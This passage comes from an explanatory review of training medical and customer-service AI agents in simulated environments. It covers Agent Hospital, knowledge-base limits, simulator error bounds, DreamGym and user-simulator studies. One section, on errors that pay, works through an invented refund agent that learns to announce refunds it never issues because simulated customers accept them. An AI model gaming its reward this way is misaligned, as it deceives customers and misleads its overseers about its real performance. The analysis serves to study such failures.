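| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 742 | 995 | 1,123 | 1,210 |
| Medprompt | 939 | 1,139 | 1,165 | 1,214 |
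| MedAgent-Zero | 946 | 1,142 | 1,174 | 1,224 |
| MedAgent-Zero plus MedQA's training questions | 978 | 1,161 | 1,181 | 1,224 |

With GPT-4o, MedAgent-Zero scored 92.22% and Medprompt 91.52%, a difference of nine questions. The probability of a gap this large arising by chance depends on how many questions the two methods answered differently. If they differed on about 60, two equally good methods would end up nine or more questions apart roughly three times in ten. MedAgent-Zero was ahead with all four base models, which suggests a small real advantage, but the four comparisons are not independent because they use the same questions.

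Part of the lead over Medprompt probably comes from the choice of settings. Li and colleagues tried seven combinations of retrieved cases and rules on the MedQA questions themselves, and 92.22% is the best result. The other six scored between 91.04% and 92.07%. The average over all seven is 91.66%, which amounts to only about two more correct answers than Medprompt.

I find the near-tie with Medprompt more interesting than the lead. Medprompt gives the model similar solved questions from MedQA's training set, so it depends on human labels. MedAgent-Zero reached about the same level using generated patients and medical documents instead. When the team also added human-labelled questions to the case base, GPT-3.5 answered 32 more questions correctly and GPT-4o seven more, but o1-preview did not improve.

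The base model matters more than either method. GPT-3.5 with both stores answered 946 questions correctly, which is fewer than GPT-4 managed alone.

### How much came from treating patients

Doctor agents in Agent Hospital also learn from medical documents. A language model turns the documents into multiple-choice questions, the agent answers them, and the correctly answered ones go into the case base. The first version used about five million tokens of medical news and four million from the Merck Manuals, a standard medical reference. Some of the improvement on the exam could therefore have come from these documents rather than from simulated patients.

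The first version makes it possible to separate the two. On the exam, its stored cases came only from documents and its rules only from simulated patients. With GPT-4, the numbers of correct answers out of 72 were:

- 62 with neither store
- 65 with the rules from patients
- 66 with the cases from documents
- 67 with both

Treating patients thus added three correct answers by itself, but only one when the agent had already read the documents. With GPT-3.5 it added two, from 59 to 61. Another table seems to show a larger effect, with GPT-4 rising from 62 correct answers at zero patients to 67 after 8,000. However, 62 is the score with neither store, so the gain appears to include what the documents contributed. Li and colleagues attribute a dip at 4,000 patients in the same table to unhelpful experience, but with GPT-4 the dip is only two questions, which chance is enough to explain.

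In the third version, GPT-4o answered 1,151 of the 1,273 questions correctly when asked to reason step by step without the case base or the rules. It answered 1,154 correctly with only the case base, 1,163 with only the rules, and 1,174 with both. The rules seem to help more than the cases, and using both seems to help most. But the case base now mixes solved patients with questions from documents, so these figures don't isolate the effect of practice. The best evidence that practice helps comes from the respiratory department, where accuracy on related MedQA questions generally rose as the agent treated more patients. Li and colleagues call this result preliminary.

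Zhang (2026), in *MedEvoEval*, tested a similar kind of learning separately. The doctor agent has fixed weights, as in Agent Hospital, but it has to question the patient and order tests within a budget of ten actions. After each case, a second model writes short rules from the agent's successes and failures. The agent went through the same 500 cases several times:

| Condition | Fully correct diagnoses |
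|---|---|
| 500 cases, no memory | 9.2% |
| Same cases, first pass with memory | 13.6% |
| Second pass | 27.6% |
| Third pass | 34.2% |
| 200 new cases, no memory | 26.0% |
| Same 200 cases, memory from the earlier passes | 29.5% |

Accuracy more than tripled on cases the agent had seen before. On new cases it rose by 3.5 percentage points, or seven patients, which was not statistically significant. The memory did save about one action per new case and improve a combined score for quality and cost, and both effects were significant.

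Zhang's result does not refute Agent Hospital's, because Zhang's agent learned from 500 cases rather than 20,000 and used a fairly weak base model. But it suggests why accuracy rose so much more inside the simulation than on the exam. Each test patient in Agent Hospital is new, but the program generated it from the same encyclopedia entries as thousands of earlier patients, so it resembles those earlier cases more than an exam question does.

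### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

Li and colleagues base their analogy with AlphaGo Zero on the amount of practice a simulation allows. A human doctor might need two years to see 10,000 patients, while a doctor agent can treat that many in days, and the supply of simulated patients is in principle unlimited. They argue that if what the agents learn also works on real medical problems, it should be possible to create superhuman AI doctors, as AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go. They describe their approach as a combination of AlphaGo Zero and Smallville, a simulated town where 25 language-model agents plan their days and talk to their neighbours.

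Of the five conditions that AlphaGo Zero met, the verdict is the one Agent Hospital comes closest to meeting. Comparing an answer with the record takes almost no effort and needs no human. But a match shows only that the doctor agent has identified the disease the program started from. The agent can match the record and still be wrong about the patient, as with the two-week bronchitis. The verdict in Go can't be wrong in this way because the rules define what winning is.

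The simulator is a language model working from an encyclopedia, with no exact rules to determine what happens next, and such simulators make errors. The doctor's actions also change the simulation much less than a player's moves change a Go board. The model writes Morgan's test results before he sees the doctor, and ordering a test only reveals them, so as a training environment the hospital is closer to a very large bank of exam questions than to a game.

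In self-play, one side loses every game, however strong the program becomes, so there is always a mistake to learn from. Agent Hospital's doctors have no opponent, and the generated patients do not become harder as the doctors improve. At 95% accuracy, at most one patient in 20 leads to a new rule, and Li and colleagues found that rules accumulated more slowly as treatment went on. Because the team controls the mix of diseases, it could generate more of the patients its doctors get wrong, but this would not add diseases missing from the encyclopedia.

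Agent Hospital also has no search. Its doctor agent retrieves similar past cases, whereas AlphaGo Zero looked ahead at possible future positions. The nearest equivalent comes after a mistake, when the agent sees the true answer in the record and writes a rule. It then knows more than it did when it made the diagnosis, much as AlphaGo Zero's search probabilities π were better than the network's first guess p. But the agent has nothing more to gain once it agrees with the record, while AlphaGo Zero's search kept improving as the network improved.

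Finally, the training environment matches the test environment only when the test patients are also simulated. MedQA already differs from the training environment, and a clinic differs even more, because real patients forget things, leave things out and have several conditions at once.

### Later versions and use in hospitals

In the third version of the paper, Li and colleagues list three limitations: the base model can't learn, the doctors recommend only high-level treatment plans, and doctors from different departments can't consult each other. In the first version, they also warned that generated records might differ from real ones. They expect that AI doctors could inherit and amplify biases in their training data, and propose to counter this by controlling the mix of generated patients.

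*Doctor-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same institute, removed the first limitation. It trained a model with eight billion parameters through conversations with simulated patients. The model still has a store of past experience, but training also updates its weights with GRPO, the method used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model scored 36.29 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, compared with 26.38 for UltraMedical-70B, a medical model almost nine times its size.

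Doctor-R1 resembles AlphaGo Zero more than Agent Hospital does in that it updates the model's weights, but its reward is less like AlphaGo Zero's. The final diagnosis earns 1, 0.5 or 0 points depending on how it compares with the true one. An evaluator model also grades every turn of the conversation on eight qualities, including safety, reasoning and empathy. Much of the reward therefore comes from a model's grades, whereas Agent Hospital used only the comparison with the record.

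The hospital has moved toward real patients. Tsinghua University launched the Tsinghua AI Agent Hospital in April 2025, with pilots planned at Beijing Tsinghua Changgung Hospital in departments such as general practice and respiratory medicine (Tsinghua University, 2025). *Tsinghua's AI healthcare system test bridges hope and caution amid global scrutiny* (Wei, 2026) reports that by February 2026 trials were running in six Beijing hospitals and two in Guangxi, and had opened to the general public. One 80-year-old patient liked how the system organised her medical history but wondered who would be liable if its advice caused harm.

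In October 2026 the institute's spin-off company, Tairex, released a system that addresses the third limitation on the list by letting AI doctors from different specialties consult each other. *多智能体协同生态系统将构建医生分身智能体* (马, 2026) reports that the company has built 54 AI doctors and millions of generated patients covering more than 10,000 diseases. The AI doctors now practise in the virtual world first, then are checked and fine-tuned in real clinics. Human doctors make the final decisions.

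The company reports an accuracy above 96% on MedQA. MedQA is no longer a demanding test, since by January 2025 o1-preview alone had scored 95.05%, and MedAgent-Zero with o1-preview 96.15%. More than 40 doctors at Changgung use the system regularly, and the company says it has made them 30% more efficient, based on the length of outpatient visits. A tool that only wrote up notes and summarised histories might save as much time. Testing whether the generated patients made the AI doctors better at medicine would require comparing the same model with and without that practice on real cases.

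## What a domain knowledge base supplies

In Agent Hospital an encyclopedia does several jobs at once, and it is easier to judge them separately. Take an encyclopedia entry on heart attacks. Suppose it states that most patients are over 50, that smoking raises the risk, that the main symptoms are crushing chest pain and sweating, and that blood tests show high levels of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. A training loop can use this entry in four ways:

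- To constrain the generator of cases. A language model reads the entry and writes a patient to match, such as a 61-year-old smoker with crushing chest pain and high troponin.
- To supply the correct answer. The program started from this entry, so it accepts only "heart attack" as the doctor agent's diagnosis. If the entry recommends aspirin, the program can mark the treatment as well.
- To filter out bad cases. The generator may write a patient whose troponin is still normal a day after the pain began. A checking program compares each record with the entry and discards the ones that conflict with it.
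- To serve as memory. When a new patient arrives with chest pain, the doctor agent can look up the entry before it decides.

Mistakes in the memory are the easiest to repair, because once an editor corrects the text, the agent's next answer will draw on the new version. Mistakes in the generated cases or their answers last longer, because the agent has already trained on them. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* describes a later version of AMIE, Google's conversational system for diagnosis, that uses a knowledge base as memory. The system consults clinical guidelines and drug formularies (reference lists of medicines) while it reasons about a patient's care.

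### A substitute for the rules of Go

In the analogy with AlphaGo Zero, the knowledge base plays the role of the rules of Go. Like the rules, it can settle any number of cases, and it excludes impossible patients just as the rules exclude illegal moves. The learner can't change either one. Just as AlphaGo Zero couldn't win more games by redefining a win, a doctor agent can't make a wrong diagnosis correct by arguing for it.

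*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a self-training loop needs an outside source of information. A model that trains on its own unchecked questions and answers compounds its factual errors. And if the question writer knows only what the solver knows, it can't really challenge the solver, so the questions become simpler and more repetitive.

A system built at Meta draws its questions from 20,000 documents on mathematics and general subjects. One model plays two roles. As the Challenger, it reads a passage and writes a question whose answer comes from that passage. As the Reasoner, it answers the question without seeing the passage. Training raised a four-billion-parameter base model's average score on 11 tests of mathematics and reasoning from 35.8% to 44.9%. R-Zero, which uses no documents, reached 39.5%.

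R-Zero differs from SPICE in other ways too, so removing the documents from SPICE itself is a better test. Liu and colleagues did this and got 43.9% with documents and 40.7% without. The documents help, but more than half of the improvement came without them.

The analogy is weaker for the base's contents because an encyclopedia, unlike the rules of Go, doesn't settle every case. Li and colleagues print part of the COVID-19 entry they used for Agent Hospital. The excerpt lists a dry throat alongside septic shock and multiple organ failure without giving their frequencies. The language model that generates the patients has to supply those frequencies itself, so its guesses stand in for part of the rules.

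Encyclopedias also describe the average patient. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) prints the prompts used to write simulated patients for AMIE's training. For each disease, a program retrieved 60 passages from the web, 20 each on who gets it, its symptoms and its management. A language model then judged each passage, for example on whether it was "a good description of common" symptoms, and the program dropped those that failed. The filter was meant to remove irrelevant text, but a model that applied this criterion literally would also reject a passage about a rare form of the disease, because it isn't a good description of the common symptoms.

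Encyclopedias also contain mistakes. The printed English version of the COVID-19 entry recommends "ambavir", "romisivir" and "monolavir", which look like mistranslations of amubarvimab, romlusevimab and molnupiravir. A doctor would probably notice, but a program that compared prescriptions with the entry word for word would mark the correct names as wrong.

### A heart attack without chest pain

Some people have heart attacks without chest pain, especially older people and people with diabetes. They may only feel breathless, sick or tired. Suppose the encyclopedia omits this, so every simulated heart attack comes with chest pain. The table compares 1,000 simulated emergency patients with 1,000 real ones (the figures are invented).

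| Patients | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack with chest pain | 100 | 80 |
| Heart attack without chest pain | 0 | 20 |
| Other illness with chest pain | 400 | 400 |
| Other illness without chest pain | 500 | 500 |
| Share of patients without chest pain who have a heart attack | 0% | 3.8% |

In the simulation, diagnosing a heart attack in a patient without chest pain is always wrong, so the doctor agent learns to rule out heart attacks whenever there is no chest pain. In a real emergency department, a 3.8% risk of heart attack is high enough to justify a troponin test. The agent doesn't order one and misses all 20 patients who have a heart attack without chest pain, although its accuracy over all 1,000 patients could still be 98%.

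More practice makes this worse. Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple estimate, 1/(n + 2), for the probability of something that has not happened in n cases. After 10 simulated patients without chest pain, the agent would put the risk of a heart attack at about 8% and might still order the test. After 500 the estimate is 0.2%, and after 10,000 it is 0.01%. A doctor would see a heart attack in about one of every 26 real patients without chest pain.

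The language model behind the generator was probably pretrained on descriptions of painless heart attacks, so it might generate a few such cases anyway. But the filter compares each patient with the entry and discards the ones without chest pain. The two uses of the base then reinforce each other, because the filter removes the cases that would have corrected the agent.

### Patient records instead of an encyclopedia

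One remedy is to build the environment from real patients, including those who don't fit the textbook. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, used 114,239 records covering 4,897 diseases from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital patients. A record contains results only for the tests that doctors ordered, but an agent may request others. The team therefore trained a language model, DiagGym, to generate a result for whatever test the agent requests, based on the patient's history, the final diagnosis and all earlier results.

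The doctor agent, DiagAgent, sees the history but not the diagnosis. It orders tests one at a time until it is ready to name the disease. Its reward is:

R = r_diag + 0.5 × r_exam + r_turn

Here r_diag is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 otherwise, and r_turn is 0.1 if the agent finishes within 12 turns. r_exam measures how well the agent's tests match a reference list drawn from the patient's record. It is twice the number of tests on both lists, divided by the lists' combined length. If the agent orders four tests and three of them are among the six on the reference list, r_exam is 6/10, which adds 0.3 to the reward.

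Practice in this environment worked better than imitation. A 14-billion-parameter model diagnosed 34.9% of test patients correctly before training. It reached 47.6% after learning to copy consultations reconstructed from the records, and 62.7% with reinforcement learning in DiagGym. Training for longer on the reconstructed consultations did not close the gap.

Records solve the problem of the painless heart attack only if a doctor recognised it at the time. If the doctor missed it, the record contains the wrong diagnosis, and the agent learns the doctor's mistake. Qiu and colleagues warn that DiagGym may be biased toward emergency and intensive care patients, because its data come mainly from those settings.

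The remedy also brings back human labels, namely the doctors' diagnoses. Agent Hospital avoids them by generating patients from general statements about diseases, but such statements leave out unusual patients. A designer who wants to include unusual patients without using human labels needs another way to learn which ones exist.

### One model as patient, doctor and judge

In each round of training, AMIE produced 11,686 consultations covering 5,230 medical conditions. The same model wrote each patient's case from the retrieved passages, played both patient and doctor, and decided when the conversation was over. It then acted as a critic that was given the true diagnosis and commented on the doctor's questions, manner and conclusions. The doctor used this feedback to redo the consultation with the same patient. After two such revisions, the consultations became training data for the next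 version of AMIE.

In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that judging a consultation is harder than deciding who won a game of Go. They used the known diagnosis as a partial substitute for a game result, discarding consultations in which the doctor failed to identify the disease.

That check is circular if the model is wrong about the disease. Suppose the model wrongly associates a disease with a rash. It generates a patient with the rash, diagnoses the disease from the rash and approves the diagnosis. All the roles agree, so the loop doesn't correct the error. A knowledge base exposes the error only if it contradicts the model. If it doesn't cover the point or contains the same mistake, the agreement shows only that the model is consistent with itself.

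A small calculation shows how misleading the scores can be. Suppose the knowledge base describes 10% of diseases wrongly, and all diseases are equally common. One agent learned the knowledge base's descriptions and another learned the true ones. Each agent recognises 95% of the patients who fit the description it learned, and none of the others.

| Agent | Accuracy on simulated patients | Accuracy on real patients |
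|---|---|---|
| Follows the base | 95% | 85.5% |
| Follows the true descriptions | 85.5% | 95% |

Training in the simulation would favour the agent that is worse with real patients, and no test on simulated patients could reveal this. Detecting it requires testing on held-out cases, whose findings and diagnoses come from neither the knowledge base nor the model. An agent that improves on these cases as well as on simulated patients has learned some medicine, while one that improves only on simulated patients has mostly learned the contents of the knowledge base.

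Even an independent model can be a poor judge. Qiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the test results that various models wrote for a patient were consistent with one another and with the patient's condition. GPT-4o approved 88.8% of the sets by DeepSeek-V3 and 92.4% of those by Qwen2.5-72B. Three experienced physicians rated the results for a random sample of 100 patients, and by majority vote approved only 54% and 44%, respectively. For DiagGym, the approval rates were close, at 96.9% from GPT-4o and 95% from the physicians.

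The team also tested DiagAgent on 1,507 cases from three other sources, where it scored 63.8% against 60.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. In full consultations on MIMIC-IV patients, it had led the next-best system by about 11 percentage points. So the skills carried over, but much of the original advantage was specific to the training hospital's patients.

These outside cases are only partly independent, because DiagGym still generated the test results. When the team supplied the results from the source and asked only for a diagnosis, DiagAgent scored 92.6% and GPT-4o 87.1%. One source was medical case reports published after January 2025, but only 631 of 3,000 were selected. Complicated reports were hard to convert into the required format, so the evaluation set probably contains fewer unusual patients than the journals do.

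AMIE's main test was more independent. Medical examination centres in Canada and India and a British examining body supplied 159 scenarios. Human actors played the patients in text conversations with AMIE or one of 20 primary care physicians. Specialists judged AMIE's diagnoses more accurate than the physicians' and rated it higher on 30 of 32 criteria. However, the training data also included 89,027 real medical conversations, and the comparison with physicians doesn't show how much the simulated ones contributed. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that AMIE has since diagnosed real patients with high accuracy, measured against diagnoses later confirmed by tests.

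### What a loop can add to its base

A training loop can produce knowledge that its knowledge base doesn't state. Suppose one entry records that the antibiotic clarithromycin blocks the enzyme CYP3A4. Another records that this enzyme breaks down the cholesterol drug simvastatin, which can damage muscle at high levels. Neither entry mentions the other drug, but together they imply that taking both is risky. A generator could write a case in which a patient takes both and has muscle pain, and the doctor agent could learn to spot the interaction.

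During SPICE's training, the Challenger's questions came to require more reasoning. From a passage on the sizes and distances of the Sun and Moon, it first generated a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. A later question described an imaginary planet with perfect solar eclipses and required using ratios to find the planet's distance from its star.

But no amount of practice would derive the painless heart attack from an encyclopedia that omits it. Information theory makes this precise. Let W be the facts about the world, B the base, M the pretrained model and A the trained agent. If all the training data come from B and M, then:

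I(W; A) ≤ I(W; B, M)

I(W; A) measures how much information the agent contains about the world. By the inequality, this can't exceed the information that the base and the pretrained model together contain about the world. The inequality doesn't limit how well the agent learns to use that information. In Go the limit is harmless, because the rules determine the best move in every position and the only difficulty is working it out. The symptoms of a disease don't follow from an encyclopedia in this way, so someone has to observe them in patients.

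The contents of the documents mattered in SPICE too. With only mathematics documents, the four-billion-parameter model's average score rose from about 40% to 53.4% on mathematics tests, but only from about 28% to 29.8% on general reasoning. With only general documents, it reached 44.4% on mathematics and 37.0% on general reasoning.

SPICE also passes on some facts to the Reasoner more easily than others. The Challenger's reward for a valid question is exp(−(V − 0.25)²/0.02), where V is the variance of the Reasoner's results over eight attempts, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The reward reaches its maximum of 1 when half the attempts succeed. If the Reasoner can't produce a fact, even by guessing, all eight attempts fail, V is 0, and the Challenger's reward is only 0.04. The question doesn't train the Reasoner either, because all its attempts get the same reward. A multiple-choice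 question with four options works better because random guesses succeed a quarter of the time. At that rate, the Challenger's reward is about 0.82, and training can reinforce the correct guesses.

*MedZERO* lets the loop add to the knowledge base, which starts as PrimeKG, an existing medical knowledge graph. The Examiner, the model that writes the questions, also writes new facts in three parts, such as "aspirin, treats, heart attack". While the Examiner is training, these facts go into a temporary store, which the program deletes once training ends. The trained Examiner then writes new questions and facts, and the second model, the Reasoner, answers each question nine times. If between 30% and 80% of the usable answers agree, the program keeps the question for training and adds its facts to the permanent graph.

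The paper calls this controlled knowledge accumulation. However, the test checks only whether the question is moderately difficult, so a false fact can enter the graph along with a suitable question. The table shows the four-billion-parameter version's average score across five tests under different policies for storing facts.

| Facts added to the permanent graph | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
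| None | 0 | 26.5% |
| Random selection | 2,599 | 22.7% |
| All | 5,014 | 29.8% |
| Selected by agreement | 2,599 | 33.5% |

Selection by agreement did best, but random selection scored below both storing no facts and storing all of them. A random selection should contain about half of the useful facts and half of the harmful ones, so its score should have fallen between those two. Either that selection was unlucky, or scores vary between runs for reasons that have little to do with the facts. *MedZERO* reports repeated training runs that differed by less than about a point, but they all used the same set of questions.

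Even the selected facts come from a pretrained model, so they are not new in the sense that matters for the painless heart attack. Writing them down makes them easier for the Reasoner to find.

*MedZERO* gives better evidence for the value of practice. The untrained model scored 15.5% without tools and 22.2% with web search and the knowledge graph. The trained Reasoner scored 33.5% with web search and the enlarged graph, so learning to use the sources seems to have helped more than access alone. Web search is how the system gets facts that neither the graph nor the model contains, but it did not help on average. Without web search, but still with the enlarged graph, the Reasoner's score rose to 38.3%. It improved greatly on questions about research abstracts but did worse on the expert-level exam.

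## Simulated environments and their errors

A simulator has to determine what happens after each action, and it can get this wrong even when all its facts are right. For example, a simulated patient based on a correct encyclopedia entry about a disease might, unlike a real patient, list every symptom in the first message.

### Three kinds of simulator

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) divides simulated environments into those that run on symbolic rules, including code, and those that run on a neural network. It helps to split the first group into exact rules and other code, which gives three kinds of environment.

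A program that applies the rules of Go correctly simulates the game exactly, because those rules define it. In environments defined by exact rules, the only risk apart from bugs is that people pose the wrong problem. For example, a proof checker accepts only valid steps, but someone first has to translate the theorem into its formal language. If the translation adds an assumption, the checker can certify a proof of an easier theorem. A mathematician can notice this by reading the translated statement, without reading the proof.

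Executable systems run actual software. A code sandbox runs the agent's program, and a working copy of an online shop updates the basket when the agent clicks. The copy may be out of date, or its test for success may be faulty. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, 2025) trained agents on WebArena, a set of copied websites, and found that some runs failed to execute properly and the built-in checker misjudged certain tasks. Engineers can often reproduce such faults by restoring the same state and repeating the action.

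In the third kind of environment, a language model writes the patient's reply, the customer's complaint or the next web page. The model may contradict an earlier turn, reveal something a real person would hold back, or report success after an action that would have failed. These mistakes produce no error message and read like any other text. Only someone who knows real patients, customers or websites would notice them, and nobody can read all the conversations in a large training run.

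Automatic checks also miss many faults in simulated users. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal or stopping too early. Three existing sets of quality measures detected six, five and six of them. None of the three detected users who favoured one agent, and their combined scores were even higher for users instructed to approve broken work. The team's own measures detected all ten, but the team had also chosen the faults.

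### How errors add up over an episode

An agent trained in a simulated environment also learns the simulator's errors. If simulated customers always give their order number in the first message, the agent never learns to ask for it, and gets stuck when a real customer writes only "I need help with a return".

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how much such errors can matter. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that a discount factor γ below 1 makes a reward t steps ahead count only γᵗ times as much. The value V of a policy is its expected total of discounted rewards in the real environment, and V̂ is its value in the simulator. At each step, the simulator misplaces at most a share δ of the probability of what happens next, and its reward is off by at most ε. Then, for any policy:

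|V − V̂| ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)²

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter. The lemma multiplies an error in the reward by the horizon, but it multiplies an error in the predicted next state by about the square of the horizon, because that error can affect every later step. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore treats reward errors as less severe than prediction errors.

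Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this formula exaggerates the damage over long horizons. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.02, it allows an error of 198, although the total reward can't exceed 100. The reason is that it keeps adding new errors to episodes that have already gone wrong. Lobel and Parr instead track the share of probability on which the simulator and the real environment still agree, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps. Their bound is:

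|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε)/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

With the same figures and no reward error, the bound is 66. No smaller bound is possible in general, because a constructed case reaches it.

At an error rate of 2% per step, the agreement term for a 20-step episode is 0.98²⁰, so the episode has about a 67% chance of being free of errors.

| Error per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
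| 0.5% | 95% | 90% | 78% |
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 8% |

If the only reward is 1 for success at the end, an agent's success rate in the 20-step simulator can differ from its success rate in reality by up to 33 percentage points. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time in simulation might succeed only 47% of the time in reality.

The possible loss doubles when the agent also trains in the simulator. The simulator could score the best policy 33 points too low and a worse one 33 points too high, so training could choose a policy that is really up to 66 points worse. These are worst cases, and many errors, such as the wrong colour on a button, cause no loss.

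### Why a learner finds the errors that pay

A policy's simulated value is its real value plus the simulator's error, and training increases the sum. Raising the error works just as well as raising the real value, and is often easier. The simulator's errors would usually be harmless if the agent encountered them at random, but training steers it toward errors that raise its simulated value.

Suppose an agent handles refunds (the figures here are invented). If it issues the refund, 70% of customers are satisfied, both in simulation and in reality. It can also announce a refund without issuing one. Real customers always find out, but simulated customers have no bank account to check and accept the announcement 90% of the time.

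Before training, the agent makes false announcements in 1% of conversations. Its success rate is 70.2% in simulation and 69.3% in reality, so the simulator would look excellent at this point. Under GRPO with 16 attempts per task, about 15% of groups contain at least one false announcement. Training makes false announcements more common because they earn the reward more often than proper refunds do. If training continues until the agent does nothing else, its success rate reaches 90% in simulation and falls to zero in reality.

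Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, make the same point about simulators learned from data. A simulator can predict 99% of transitions correctly and still fail on one that an agent learns to visit again and again. They propose training the simulator as one side of a game. An adversary looks for the policy whose simulated value is furthest from its real value, and the simulator then learns to reduce that gap:

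min over simulators, max over policies, of |V − V̂|

The adversary's search can provably be treated as a reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is the simulator's error at each step. In continuous control tasks, the method cut prediction error in the regions that mattered most by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. Policies trained only in the resulting simulator performed nearly as well as possible in the true environment.

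The method needs real-world observations of the situations the adversary finds. For a physical control task, that means running more trials. In the refund example, it would mean observing how real customers react to a false announcement.

### DreamGym

Chen and colleagues built DreamGym partly because WebArena was awkward to train on. They could run only four copies of its sites at once and had to reset them by hand. In DreamGym, a language model with eight billion parameters replaces the environment. They trained it on recorded steps, each paired with a stronger model's explanation of why the action led to the result. While the agent trains, the model reads the task, the history and some similar past experiences, reasons about the agent's action, and writes the next state as a short text. It also determines whether the agent has completed the task and earned the reward.

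The team trained agents based on three small language models and tested them in the original environments. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and ALFWorld consists of household tasks such as heating food and putting it away. The table gives success rates with GRPO, averaged over the three models.

| Training | Steps in the original environment | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
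| Imitation of recorded behaviour | 20,000 | 33.3% | 67.2% | 6.3% |
| Reinforcement learning in the original | 80,000 | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 63.8% | 66.5% | 11.7% |
| DreamGym, then the original | 5,000 | 72.5% | 74.4% | 11.6% |

DreamGym alone nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on WebShop and fell behind on ALFWorld. It was ahead on WebArena, but the competing method there had to learn from the faulty runs and misjudged tasks. The combination did better, beating training in the original environment in 9 of 12 comparisons on WebShop and ALFWorld with a sixteenth of the steps. These comparisons covered both GRPO and the older PPO algorithm.

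The zero in the table excludes the data used to build the simulator. For WebShop, this was 1,600 human demonstrations and 2,000 other recorded episodes, or about 36,000 steps if each episode had the ten or so steps typical of these experiments. A simulator built from only 10,000 recorded steps was still enough for an agent to exceed 50% on WebShop. The original environments are also executable simulators, so the experiment shows that a language model can simulate software, which is easier than simulating people.

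Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee related to the simulation lemma: if the agent improves enough in DreamGym, it must also improve in the original environment. The improvement has to exceed an allowance for simulator error. With γ = 0.95 and 2% error per step, that allowance is 30.4, while the total reward can't exceed 20, so the guarantee can't apply unless the error is far smaller. The team argues that the error can be very small in practice, but they checked the simulator's quality by having GPT-4o rate 100 episodes on criteria such as consistency, which doesn't measure the error per step.

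### Simulated customers and real ones

The benchmark τ-bench tests customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. The agent works with an executable database, while a language model plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models as customers in the benchmark's 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models, and its success rate reached almost 78% with some of them.

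The simulated customers were wordier, more polite and more forthcoming than people. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. In a small trial, a prompt that used the study's findings to describe how people behave made some of the model's habits more human but lowered its overall realism score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

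τ-bench counts a task as successful if the final database matches the expected one, but this check can be wrong. People judged 70.6% of the failed conversations to be successful, and a third of the passed ones to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check counts a different but valid solution as a failure, but a customer can't see the database and may wrongly believe that a request went through.

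Simulated customers can also make an agent look worse. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 τ-bench shopping tasks, three at each of six success rates with simulated customers, from 0% to 100%. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks where it had failed all five simulated attempts, and 39.0% of the time on those where its simulated success rate was 60%. Some of the first difference is probably chance, since an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would fail five times in a row about a third of the time. The second difference is harder to explain by chance.

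The simulated customers also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and in 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. An agent trained on these simulated customers would get less relevant practice for the people it already served worst.

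Those two studies tested agents that had already been trained. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how training with simulated users affects an assistant in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant with GRPO, using the same graders and changing only the simulated user. One user was a language model instructed to act like a person. Another was the same model further trained on the human messages in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

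The team then asked 283 people to work on writing tasks with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, so its training made no detectable difference. The assistant trained with the WildChat user won 58.1%.

Role-play training had looked very successful in simulation when the assistant was tested with the role-playing user. Its score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, almost matching the 88.7 of the assistant trained with the WildChat user. When both were tested with the WildChat user, the assistant trained by role-play scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5. A larger model improved the WildChat user but did not make the role-playing user significantly more useful for training. The choice of user mattered most in creative writing and made no significant difference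 in mathematics and coding, where success depends more on finding a correct answer than on interacting with the user.

### Psychiatric interviews

In October 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported a medical test of simulated training that included patients played by people (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*). The team trained a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to conduct a first psychiatric interview by text. A larger model wrote 48,243 psychiatric cases, which clinicians did not review individually. In the simulation, another model played the patients, who revealed certain facts only if the interviewer gained their trust or asked the right question. Each patient's mood and honesty started at random and changed during the conversation, so that no single strategy would always work.

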